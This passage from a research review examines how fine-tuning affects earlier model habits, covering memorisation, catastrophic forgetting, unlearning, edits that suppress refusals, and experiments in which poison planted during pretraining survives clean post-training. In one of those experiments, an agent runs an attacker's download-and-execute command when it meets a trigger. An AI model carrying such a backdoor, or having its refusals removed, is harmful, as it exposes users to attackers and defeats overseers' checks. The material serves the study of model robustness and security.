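|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 38.9% | 10.5% | 48.3% | 15.0% |
| 7B | 39.5% | 11.6% | 49.8% | 17.8% |
| 15B | 45.5% | 15.5% | 54.9% | 23.5% |

With the short prompt, the largest model lost 30 percentage points after fine-tuning, or about two-thirds of what it could recite before. The longer prompt recovered another 8 points from the same fine-tuned model, so at least some of the missing text had not been erased.

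The 7B model's score fell to 1.5% after the first epoch and rose to 11.0% after the second, even though Salerno and colleagues had filtered near-copies of the pretraining data out of the fine-tuning files. Most of what the model reproduced after the second epoch must therefore still have been stored after the first, unless it was guessable. The researchers think the model was still adjusting to the new data at that point.

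Guessing accounts for some of the matches. Before fine-tuning, the models could already complete 25% to 30% of the passages that appeared more than three times in the new files. In a sample of these completions from the 3B model, nearly all were licence notices, which look much the same everywhere. For passages that appeared only once, the rate was about 2%.

Forgetting also varied by type of text. After fine-tuning, the models could recite only 9% to 16% as many licence notices as before, compared with 46% to 55% as many samples of ordinary program logic. By this measure, the figure for dictionaries and similar data was only 23% to 35%, although Salerno and colleagues describe them as the material least affected by forgetting. The fine-tuning files came from projects with strong copyleft licences, which StarCoder2's developers had excluded from pretraining. The licence notices in these files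 may have displaced the old ones, although nobody tested this.

Word-for-word recall is also much more fragile than a habit. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it completes a 50-token passage correctly 95% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers the chance per token to 98%, it completes the passage only 36% of the time. A model could lose most of its recitations this way and still import the same libraries.

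### Behaviour can return while an edit stays in place

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (August 2026) show why a developer can't reliably judge a model's behaviour by checking whether an earlier change is still present in its weights. In five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, they found a direction in the activations associated with refusing harmful requests and edited the weights to suppress it. The models' average refusal rate on harmful requests dropped from 90% to 6%.

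The researchers then fine-tuned every weight on ordinary data. After SFT on a general instruction dataset, in which they estimate that only about 0.1% of the answers were refusals, the rate climbed back to 61%. On average, the five models lost 69% of the edit's effect. After reinforcement learning based on human preferences, the rate was 7%, and the models lost 2% of the edit's effect. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the gap doesn't show that one method preserves more of the edit's effect than the other.

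In the weights, however, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit across all 20 runs, which included a second edit to make answers shorter. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, but almost none of that change was back towards the original values.

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is the sum of contributions from two pathways, 3 from the first and 0 from the second. An edit cuts the first to 0, and later training raises the second to 3. The model then refuses as often as it did originally, even though the edit is still in place. Glass and colleagues think something like this happened, but they did not trace the pathways or establish whether the models reused old pathways or built new ones.

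They edited a direction instead of training a habit away, and neither of their target behaviours involved code. But the same arithmetic applies to a coding habit. Fine-tuning could add a contribution of −3 that cancels an old preference without changing its source, and further training could then weaken that contribution. Comparing weights can't rule this out unless we also know which pathways produce the habit.

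### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. Their theory treats a model as a compressor that has to fit several datasets at once. When a little new data arrives, the fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

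(size of dataset) × (change in the model's distance from it) ≈ the same value for every dataset

"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to springs connected end to end, where the weakest stretches the most. According to its theorem, if the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, further training should pull the model away from the fine-tuning data roughly 1,000 times as far as from the pretraining data. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of a company's house style could then easily lose that style. However, the theorem assumes that the model trains on all the data together, whereas real fine-tuning comes after pretraining and usually leaves out the earlier data.

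Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones and earlier copies on answers from later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.0961 to just 0.0002. But the two directions used different target texts, and the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict. That would give the same result without any elasticity.

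In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the negative training before the decline slowed. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. This fits the idea that models return to their pretrained behaviour, but some decline was inevitable because the second round of training directly rewarded negative answers. Using unrelated data in the second round would show whether models drift back without being trained on the opposite behaviour.

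### Evidence that training can go deeper

Fine-tuning can also create features that pretraining never produced, so the thin-layer view can't be a general law. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves this for a simple network that already has all but one of the features it needs. If the output layer learns much faster than the layer below it, the network learns the missing feature and keeps the old ones. This takes a number of examples proportional to the size of the input, however many features the network already has. The same number isn't enough for a network that starts from random weights.

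Their result also depends on the two layers learning at different speeds. If both learn at the same rate, training can substantially alter the old features. The proof covers an idealised two-layer network, which is far simpler than a code model, but it is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that a higher learning rate does more damage to old abilities. Which features training overwrites also depends on how the gradients of the old and new tasks interact.

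Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget specific material, has found both erasure and suppression. In image generators, *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) restored supposedly forgotten concepts by training a LoRA adapter on a few pictures. This worked well after short-term forgetting, but much less well where the model had replaced the concept more deeply.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found a more dependable way to remove an ability. Language models that had unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, relearned them quickly. The researchers then trained a new network from random weights to imitate the unlearned model. It behaved the same way but relearned the missing ability much more slowly, so the original's faster relearning probably came from something that doesn't show in ordinary output. Training from random weights takes far more compute than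 fine-tuning, though, which limits the method's use for a habit like naming style.

### Does fast relearning prove that the habit was still stored?

Quick relearning does not by itself show that fine-tuning only suppressed an old habit. Suppose a company trains a model to use snake_case in JavaScript, and a few steps of retraining bring camelCase back. Any model that also writes Java, where camelCase is standard, could learn to use it in JavaScript almost as quickly, even if it had never done so before. Relearning speed is therefore informative only when compared with the learning speed of a model that has the same general ability but never had the habit.

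Even with that comparison, the answer can depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) made image generators unlearn one class of picture and compared them with models retrained from scratch without it. After 50 updates on 20 examples, the unlearned models produced more of the forgotten pictures than the retrained ones did for faces, but fewer for handwritten digits. A model that had merely lost the information should relearn at about the same speed as one that never had it, so the slower relearning of digits, though seen in only a single run, suggests that the training left something behind that actively works against the old behaviour.

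In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a speech model first learned German and then switched to another language, much like a child adopted abroad. It later relearned German faster than models with no previous exposure to it. When the researchers swapped layers between this model and a comparison model, swapping the earliest layers shrank the advantage the most. This links the faster relearning to something stored in those layers, which the speed of relearning alone couldn't show.

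Another approach is to retrain a model on some of the facts it has supposedly unlearned and test whether it also recovers others that can't be inferred from them. Deeb and Roger (2024) did this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their models recovered 88% of their original accuracy for facts learned in pretraining, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the information. They also warn that tests on facts added by later fine-tuning may make unlearning look more effective than it is. A coding habit from pretraining may likewise be harder to remove than one recently added by fine-tuning.

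How much retraining recovers also depends on the data used. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) brought forgotten answers back with examples in the same sentence format but about different people or things. Those examples could not have taught the answers, so the information must have survived. Someone who retrains with differently formatted examples may see little recovery and wrongly conclude that the information is gone.

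To apply Deeb and Roger's method to a coding habit, a developer could train a model to stop using ten deprecated library calls, retrain it on five of them and test the other five. If the model starts using those again, it still contains information about them. But a model can contain information about a deprecated call without tending to use it, and retraining on five old calls may teach it a general tendency to write outdated code. The developer would therefore need a comparison model that contains information about all ten calls but has favored their replacements from the start. If retraining made the fine-tuned model use the other five calls sooner than the comparison model, the old habit probably survived too.

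## When does new training destroy what the model learned before?

Fine-tuning a code model on a company's style guide can leave it able to solve fewer ordinary programming problems, even though none of the examples taught it to fail. This is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the model stores everything it has learned in the same weights, and each training step adjusts them only for the new examples. Some of the lost abilities are only suppressed and can be recovered, but until they are, the user can't rely on them.

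### How one training step raises the old loss

The gradient of the loss on a batch of data is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. Fine-tuning computes the gradient for the new data, g_new, and moves the weights by η times that gradient in the opposite direction, where η is the learning rate. The old data has a gradient as well, g_old, but fine-tuning normally never computes it, because the old data is no longer there. To a first approximation, one step changes the loss on the old data by

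−η (g_old · g_new) = −η × |g_old| × |g_new| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients.

With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and old and new gradients of length 10, a cosine of −0.5 between the gradients raises the old loss by 0.01 × 10 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. A cosine of 0 leaves the old loss unchanged to first order. A cosine of 0.5 lowers it by 0.5, so the new training also improves the old skill.

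In code, the cosine is likely to be negative when the new examples differ from the old ones in similar contexts. If a developer trains a model on JavaScript with snake_case names, the loss on ordinary camelCase files has to rise, as the developer intends. The training does unwanted damage when the same steps also raise the loss on database queries or error handling, where the developer wanted to preserve the model's abilities.

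The formula is weak for a habit that the model has learned well. Training stops improving the old loss when its gradient is close to zero, and if |g_old| is near zero, so is the whole expression, whatever the angle. What remains is the next term of the expansion:

½ η² (g_newᵀ H g_new)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves upward as the weights move away from their old values. Suppose the curvature is 2 in the direction the weights move. The step in the example has a length of 0.1, so it raises the old loss by ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01, a negligible amount. Ten such steps in the same direction cover a distance of 1 and raise the old loss by 1. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so a long fine-tuning run can destroy what the model learned before, even if each step alone would do little harm.

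*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses this expansion to bound forgetting by half the largest curvature of the loss times the squared distance the weights move. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same analysis to language models that learn a safety task before another task. In the 2024 experiments, the safety dataset that left the model in the flattest region was also one that later training damaged less.

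Training on an old task doesn't always reach that flat point. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) measured both terms in small image networks and found that the slope caused 57% of the damage in one test where forgetting was slow. In a fast-forgetting test on the same kind of network, curvature caused 77%. Curvature also caused most of the damage when the network used frozen pretrained features, a setup that is probably closer to fine-tuning a large model.

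The loss is also insensitive to changes in a coding habit. A model that imports library A 80% of the time, matching its training data, has an average loss of about 0.500 on that choice. If fine-tuning lowers the rate to 70%, the loss rises only to 0.526. Even at 50%, where the habit is gone, the loss is 0.693. A study that tracks only the average loss over a large body of old text could therefore miss a change in habit that users would notice.

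### Similar data, large steps and long training

New code that resembles the old code can strengthen or weaken a habit, depending on whether it makes the same choices. If it does, the gradients from the old and new code have a positive cosine, and training reinforces the habit. New code that looks the same but makes the opposite choice interferes most, because it changes the same features in the opposite direction. Unrelated data may do little harm at first but still move the weights a long way.

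The learning rate used in fine-tuning affects how much of its earlier ability a model loses. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters on a dataset of assistant conversations at a range of learning rates. They compared models that had reached the same loss on the new data, so that none had learned more of it than another. Those trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

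The measured angle between the main directions of a model's activations before and after fine-tuning grew roughly in proportion to the size of each step, while the gain on the new task grew more slowly. Larger steps can therefore do more damage to reach the same result. As an invented example, suppose a small step lowers the new loss by 1 unit and rotates the features by 1, while a step twice as large lowers the loss by 1.6 and rotates them by 2. Lowering the loss by 8 then takes either eight small steps, with a total rotation of 8, or five large steps, with a total rotation of 10.

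Rofin and colleagues also offer an explanation for the earlier finding that models with longer pretraining can forget more during fine-tuning. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in a sharper region of the loss. H is larger there, so the same change in the weights raises the loss more. A better pretrained model can therefore perform worse after fine-tuning. Their models are small by current standards, and they measured general abilities, so it is unclear how much this affects a particular coding habit in a large model.

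Longer training destroys more of what the model learned before, as the squared distance suggests. A developer can easily limit the damage by stopping once the new habit is reliable, because extra passes over the same examples keep moving the weights after the model has stopped learning anything useful from them.

### Full fine-tuning against LoRA

LoRA makes only small additions to the weights, which limits how the model can change. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran the standard early test of whether this reduces forgetting, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B, a general model from 2023, on either code or mathematics, and measured forgetting by averaging its scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

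In one experiment, the model trained on 20 billion tokens of Python. The table gives its final scores, as fractions of 1.

| Method | HumanEval (the new skill) | Common sense and science (the old skills) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.263 | 0.545 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.224 | 0.617 |

LoRA kept more of the model's old skills than full fine-tuning did, but it also learned less of the new one. The model reached about the same HumanEval score as LoRA's best after only 4 billion tokens of full fine-tuning, so LoRA may have kept more of the old skills partly because it learned less.

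The better evidence comes from training on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, repeated for up to 16 passes. LoRA at rank 256 matched the best HumanEval score of full fine-tuning (0.498 against 0.497) and still forgot less. At rank 64 it preserved more, scoring 0.509 on the old skills against 0.414 for full fine-tuning, but its HumanEval score after four passes was only 0.417. Raising the rank thus increases both learning and forgetting. In mathematics, LoRA's advantage mostly disappeared, and Biderman and colleagues judged full fine-tuning the better compromise for mathematical questions and answers.

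This study used code as the new training material, so it provides little direct evidence about old coding habits, but one side result is more relevant. Across many solutions to the same HumanEval problems, the fully fine-tuned model tended to produce a limited set, while the LoRA model produced a wider range that looked more like the original model's. A developer who wants to remove an old way of writing code might see that resemblance as a drawback.

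### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

The type of training can matter more than the number of weights it changes. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured how performance on the others changed. For SFT, a larger Llama model wrote the example answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the rest, in percentage points.

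| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative drop means a slight improvement. The losses from SFT are very large, partly because of its settings. A related form of SFT with a tenth of the learning rate forgot less but did not match the gains on the target task, even with more passes over the data.

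RL differs from SFT in several ways, and the researchers tested them separately. Many RL systems penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. Removing this penalty changed little, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. GRPO's comparison of attempts within a group doesn't explain the gap either. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without that step, learned less but showed similarly little forgetting in most cases. The remaining possible explanation is the source of the training text. In RL the model trains on its own current outputs, called on-policy data, whereas the text in an SFT dataset usually comes from elsewhere.

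This probably matters because of how the loss works. When the model gives a token in a training example probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A token the model already gives 90% gets a push of 0.1, and a token it gives 1% gets a push of 0.99. Text by another author contains many small choices of wording, layout and order that the model gives low probability but that have nothing to do with the task. SFT trains the model towards all of them. The model's own answers contain far fewer, so less of the change from RL goes to things that don't affect the reward.

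Chen, Razin and colleagues found that SFT still caused heavy forgetting when they used correct answers that the starting model had generated. Those answers are no longer on-policy once training has changed the model. When the model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass, SFT reached a similar or higher score on the target task with little or no forgetting.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a single quantity that predicts the loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, measured on prompts from the new task:

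KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log( π₀(y) / π(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The divergence is zero if the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Measuring it doesn't require any of the old data.

SFT can cause a large divergence without any benefit. Suppose a model solves a task equally well in camelCase, which it uses 80% of the time, and snake_case, which it uses the other 20%. If the SFT examples use snake_case and training raises its share to 95%, the divergence on the naming choice alone is 0.8 log(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.95), or about 1.9. RL that rewards passing tests favors neither style, so its divergence on this choice can stay near zero.

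Shenfeld and colleagues first tested the idea on a small network that was trained on pictures of digits and clothing, then trained further to tell even digits from odd ones. A curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. A curve of this kind accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models with 3 billion parameters, which were trained on mathematics, science or the use of software tools. The tests of the language models' old skills included HumanEval.

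The researchers also found the set of correct labels closest to the small network's existing outputs. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. So RL isn't inherently better at preventing forgetting in this setting, and SFT on well-chosen examples can do as well or better. This suggests that developers could fine-tune a model on its own code, edited only to change the habit in question, instead of on other people's programs that follow the desired style.

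Researchers disagree about whether KL is the real cause of forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that the relationship between the two did not always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that KL doesn't fully predict forgetting, and looked instead at the attention heads that make up a model's internal circuits. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, SFT taught a science task faster than RL but disrupted more of the original circuits.

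The observation that RL causes less forgetting than SFT has held up better than the explanations for it. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared several reasoning models with versions that had further RL, and found a negligible loss in the ability to follow instructions. In the ReCode experiments on library updates, SFT also lowered one model's general coding score far more than RL did.

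### Can training on ordinary text make code less secure?

Forgetting can affect a model's code even when the new training data contains no code. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of security in AI coding tools that includes new experiments, reports that fine-tuning on public web comments made two models, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, write more vulnerable code, though the code still worked.

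The researchers built two sets of 2,000 comments, one toxic and one benign, each with about 144,000 tokens, and trained the models on one or the other with LoRA. Each resulting model then answered the HumanEval problems five times. The researchers checked the programs with two automatic tools, Bandit for security problems in Python and Pylint for programming errors in general.

The headline averages, 27.3% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen, are relative increases, not percentage points. They compare models trained on toxic comments with models trained on benign ones, not with untrained models. The table adds the percentages from the two checkers for each matched pair of runs.

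| Model and training | Untuned | Benign comments | Toxic comments | Toxic relative to benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 pass | 14.4% | 14.9% | 18.4% | +24% |
| Llama, 8 passes, other settings also higher | 14.4% | 15.5% | 20.3% | +31% |
| Qwen, 1 pass | 10.0% | 11.2% | 12.4% | +10% |
| Qwen, 1 pass, doubled learning rate | 10.0% | 17.8% | 19.3% | +9% |
| Qwen, 2 passes | 10.0% | 11.8% | 13.4% | +13% |
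| Qwen, 8 passes | 10.0% | 10.0% | 12.4% | +24% |

The 27.3% is the mean of the two Llama rows. The 9.5% is the mean of only the first two Qwen rows, and the mean of all four is about 14%. The relevant baseline for the effect of non-code training itself is the untuned model, and Wu, Li and colleagues report relative increases over it of 16% for benign comments and 34% for toxic ones. The benign results varied widely. Benign comments barely affected Llama, while for Qwen the increase ranged from zero after eight passes to 77% after a single pass at the doubled learning rate.

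The claim that the code still worked also needs qualifying. Llama's pass@1 was 48.5% before training. It fell in three of the five fine-tuned versions, to as low as 41.6%, and rose in the other two. Qwen's score never fell, but it started at only 15.9%, which is implausibly low because a much smaller model from the same family did far better on the stricter HumanEval+ in the ReCode tests. Perhaps the test rejected many correct programs because of how Qwen formatted its answers. If so, some of the change in flagged code could also come from formatting.

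Pylint flagged most of the problems. In the one-pass Llama run on toxic comments, the share flagged by Bandit fell from 1.19% to 0.95%, while the share flagged by Pylint rose from 13.2% to 17.5%. The researchers had switched off several warnings unrelated to security, but Pylint errors are still often ordinary mistakes that no attacker could exploit.

The difference between toxic and benign training was statistically significant in both Llama pairs and in one of the four Qwen pairs. These tests compare repeated answers from the same trained models, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. The experiment provides fair evidence that a small amount of hostile text can lower the quality of a general model's code, and weaker evidence that harmless text does the same. It doesn't show whether the cause is forgetting or a broader change in behaviour of the kind seen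 in emergent misalignment.

### Does it matter when the model saw the data?

Two models can perform equally well on a task and still differ in how easily later training destroys that skill. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* by controlling all three stages of training. They pretrained small models on general web text, post-trained them on a specialised dataset (music, in the main example), and then fine-tuned them on unrelated data (chemistry), as a customer might.

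Some models also saw part of the music data during pretraining, mixed in with the web text. All the models then trained on music until they stopped improving, and their losses on it were nearly the same. The more music data a model had seen during pretraining, the less of it the model forgot when it then trained on chemistry.

Those models had also seen more music data in total, which could explain the result. So in a second experiment, every model saw each music example exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Moving examples into pretraining made the models worse at music right after post-training but better after the chemistry training. Early exposure also improved the trade-off when instruction-following data replaced the music or chemistry data, and it did so in models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters.

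Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network in which each feature's strength is a product u × v, with one factor from each layer. The gradient for u is proportional to v and the gradient for v is proportional to u, so if both are zero, neither can grow. A model pretrained without music therefore has no music feature, and post-training can only fit music by changing features it shares with other subjects. Later training on chemistry reverses those changes. A model pretrained on some music has a separate feature for it. Chemistry examples don't activate that feature, so its gradient is zero and the music skill survives.

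The assumption that missing features can't appear later is specific to this linear network. Boursier and Flammarion prove that a different simple network can learn a missing feature during fine-tuning. The protection also depends on the later data not involving the special feature. That is plausible when a model trains on music and then chemistry, but much less so when it learns a naming style and then trains on more code, because every program contains names.

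Two less demanding measures during post-training also helped: mixing in 1% of the general web text (replay) and switching off random parts of the network at each step (dropout). Both worked best when combined with early exposure, though replay did less for the specialised skill in the larger models. Feng and colleagues measured everything by loss, tested no code and did not try reinforcement learning as the final stage.

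Pretraining data has a similar influence on safety. Feng and colleagues cite Maini and colleagues (2025), who proposed filtering and rewriting pretraining data to make models safer, and Sam and colleagues (2026), who found that such measures work better the earlier they begin. Other researchers cite this work to support the stronger claim that unsafe behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove afterwards. The timing result supports that claim only indirectly, since a measure that starts earlier also covers more of training. Deeb and Roger's unlearning results are also consistent with that claim.

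If the pattern holds for code, a library preference that a model learned throughout pretraining should outlast one that a company added in a short round of SFT. The added preference could appear just as strong right after training, then disappear when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose. A developer can check for this before release by fine-tuning a copy on unrelated code and measuring the preference again.

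## Does poison planted in pretraining survive clean post-training?

If habits learned in pretraining tend to outlast those added later, an attacker who plants text in the pretraining data might influence a model even when its developer has checked every post-training example. Testing this is expensive because researchers have to pretrain poisoned models from scratch and compare them with clean ones. Only a few groups have done so, all with models much smaller than commercial ones.

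### Four kinds of poison

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and consisted of user-assistant conversations. Each model received one kind of poison, then went through SFT and DPO on clean data meant to make it helpful and safe. The researchers called an attack persistent if the finished model still behaved measurably differently from one trained without the poison.

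| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After clean SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Persisted |
| Answering harmful requests (a jailbreak) | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or giving a false answer to a factual comparison | No | Persisted |

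The last kind of poison covered 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons. For each pair, Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions in the poison and kept 10 for testing. On the test questions, the poisoned models gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite more often than clean models did.

The jailbreak failed, but its trigger often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text, which did not happen with the clean models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to write coherent harmful answers. The models had seen only about 5% of the data in the full training run they were copying, and the 7-billion-parameter one averaged 51% on eight standard tests, against 63% for the fully trained original. If the models were too weak, the result is weak evidence about whether safety training can remove a jailbreak that a stronger model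 has learned properly.

A measurable difference can also be small. For most of the attacks, the researchers could measure the effect only after post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it the clean training removed.

### A fixed number of documents

Zhang and colleagues kept the poison at a fixed share of the data in most of their experiments. Souly and colleagues tested whether that share matters or only the number of poisoned documents. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

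The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. To detect it, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. They counted the attack as a clear success if adding the trigger raised perplexity by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

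The effect differed somewhat across model sizes. Charts in the summary from Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, show that 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and the larger models' by roughly 400 to 520. With 500 documents, the increase ended between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

None of these 72 models went through post-training. Souly and colleagues used a method that needed less compute to study what clean training does to a backdoor. They took partly trained copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued pretraining with poisoned text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Without the trigger, the model kept writing in English as reliably as before. In runs that used entirely poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German after lookalikes of the trigger too, which lowered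 its near-trigger accuracy somewhat. Further clean pretraining brought that accuracy back to nearly 100%.

The backdoor faded slowly. In one run of about 1,000 clean steps, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100. Three other backdoors, which all worked almost perfectly at first, decayed at different speeds over at least 1,700 clean steps (1,700 steps is only about 1% of Pythia's full pretraining). Souly and colleagues drew no general rule from so few cases.

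Clean fine-tuning worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 examples in which the user wrote in German and the model answered in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had already received general instruction training. Further clean fine-tuning also greatly weakened backdoors the researchers had planted in other models through fine-tuning.

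But those 2,000 examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, which was writing in German. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to match it. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

### An agent that runs a planted command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed the poison all the way from pretraining to a working agent. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then trained the models to answer requests with terminal commands, using only clean data:

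- SFT on about 144,000 examples, a mixture of command-line tasks, general questions and safe answers
- DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers chosen for safety
- RL on 200 command-line tasks

The poison taught the models to respond to a trigger with one fixed command, which would download and run a program the attacker chose. One type of trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was a kind of ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. The researchers tested each type with about 1,000 new prompts and gave the model 32 tries per prompt.

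These are the averages over three training runs for the 4-billion-parameter model, with 0.1% poison written as statements of the rule:

| Trigger | Measure | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | At least one success in 32 tries | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| | Single try | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | At least one success in 32 tries | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
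| | Single try | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues put the 32-try figures first because an attacker may get many chances and needs only one success. The single-try figures, about one in two for ordinary text and one in fifty for the rare string, are closer to the risk in one encounter with the trigger.

The backdoor also works much better on some prompts than on others. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command on each try, about 44% of them would produce it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, and differences between the training runs are too small to explain the gap. Most of these prompts were therefore very unlikely to produce the command, while the few that did produced it in about one try in six.

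On 300 ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models produced the planted command 0.0% of the time after every stage of post-training. Models pretrained without poison never produced it, even with a trigger present. When Hu and colleagues ran the rare-string tasks without the rare string, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of single tries, and in at most 1.0% of prompts over 32 tries.

The researchers report no matching test for the ordinary-text trigger, in which the requests stay the same and only the trigger changes. The requests used with that trigger were to set something up, where downloading and running a script is a fairly normal step. They had removed requests of that sort from the rare-string tasks, so some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers.

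### Why the behaviour appeared only after SFT

A model fresh from pretraining continues text. It hasn't learned the chat format used in the tests, or that it should answer a request with a command, so it rarely gets as far as choosing between a safe command and the planted one. The chance of seeing the planted behaviour is roughly

P(planted command) = P(writes a command) × P(picks the planted one, given that it writes a command)

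Suppose that when the trigger is present, half of the commands the model writes are the planted one, both before and after SFT. If the pretrained model writes a command in 2% of its answers, the planted one appears in 1%. If SFT then teaches the model to write a command every time, the planted one appears in 50%, even though SFT hasn't strengthened the link between the trigger and the planted command. Testing only the pretrained model would therefore greatly underestimate how often the planted command appears after SFT.

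One of the three 4-billion-parameter runs doesn't fit this pattern. With the ordinary-text trigger, that model produced the command for 85.0% of prompts before SFT, while the other two did so for less than 5%.

DPO and RL then changed little, probably because the backdoor was rarely active during either stage. The models didn't produce the planted command without the trigger, so RL would hardly ever have penalized it. The DPO pairs concerned harmful requests and are unlikely to have contained the trigger. However, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during SFT in a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

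### Stated rules and sample dialogues

Hu and colleagues tried two forms of poison. One consisted of sample dialogues in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The other stated the connection between the two as a fact in ordinary prose. After all the post-training, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the command at least once in 32 tries for these shares of prompts:

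| Trigger | Stated rules | Sample dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The researchers think that dialogues planted in pretraining teach a pattern of response, which clean post-training dialogues can overwrite because they cover the same kind of situation. A stated rule is more like knowledge. Post-training teaches the model how to act as an agent, but not that the rule is false, so the model can still use the rule when it chooses a command.

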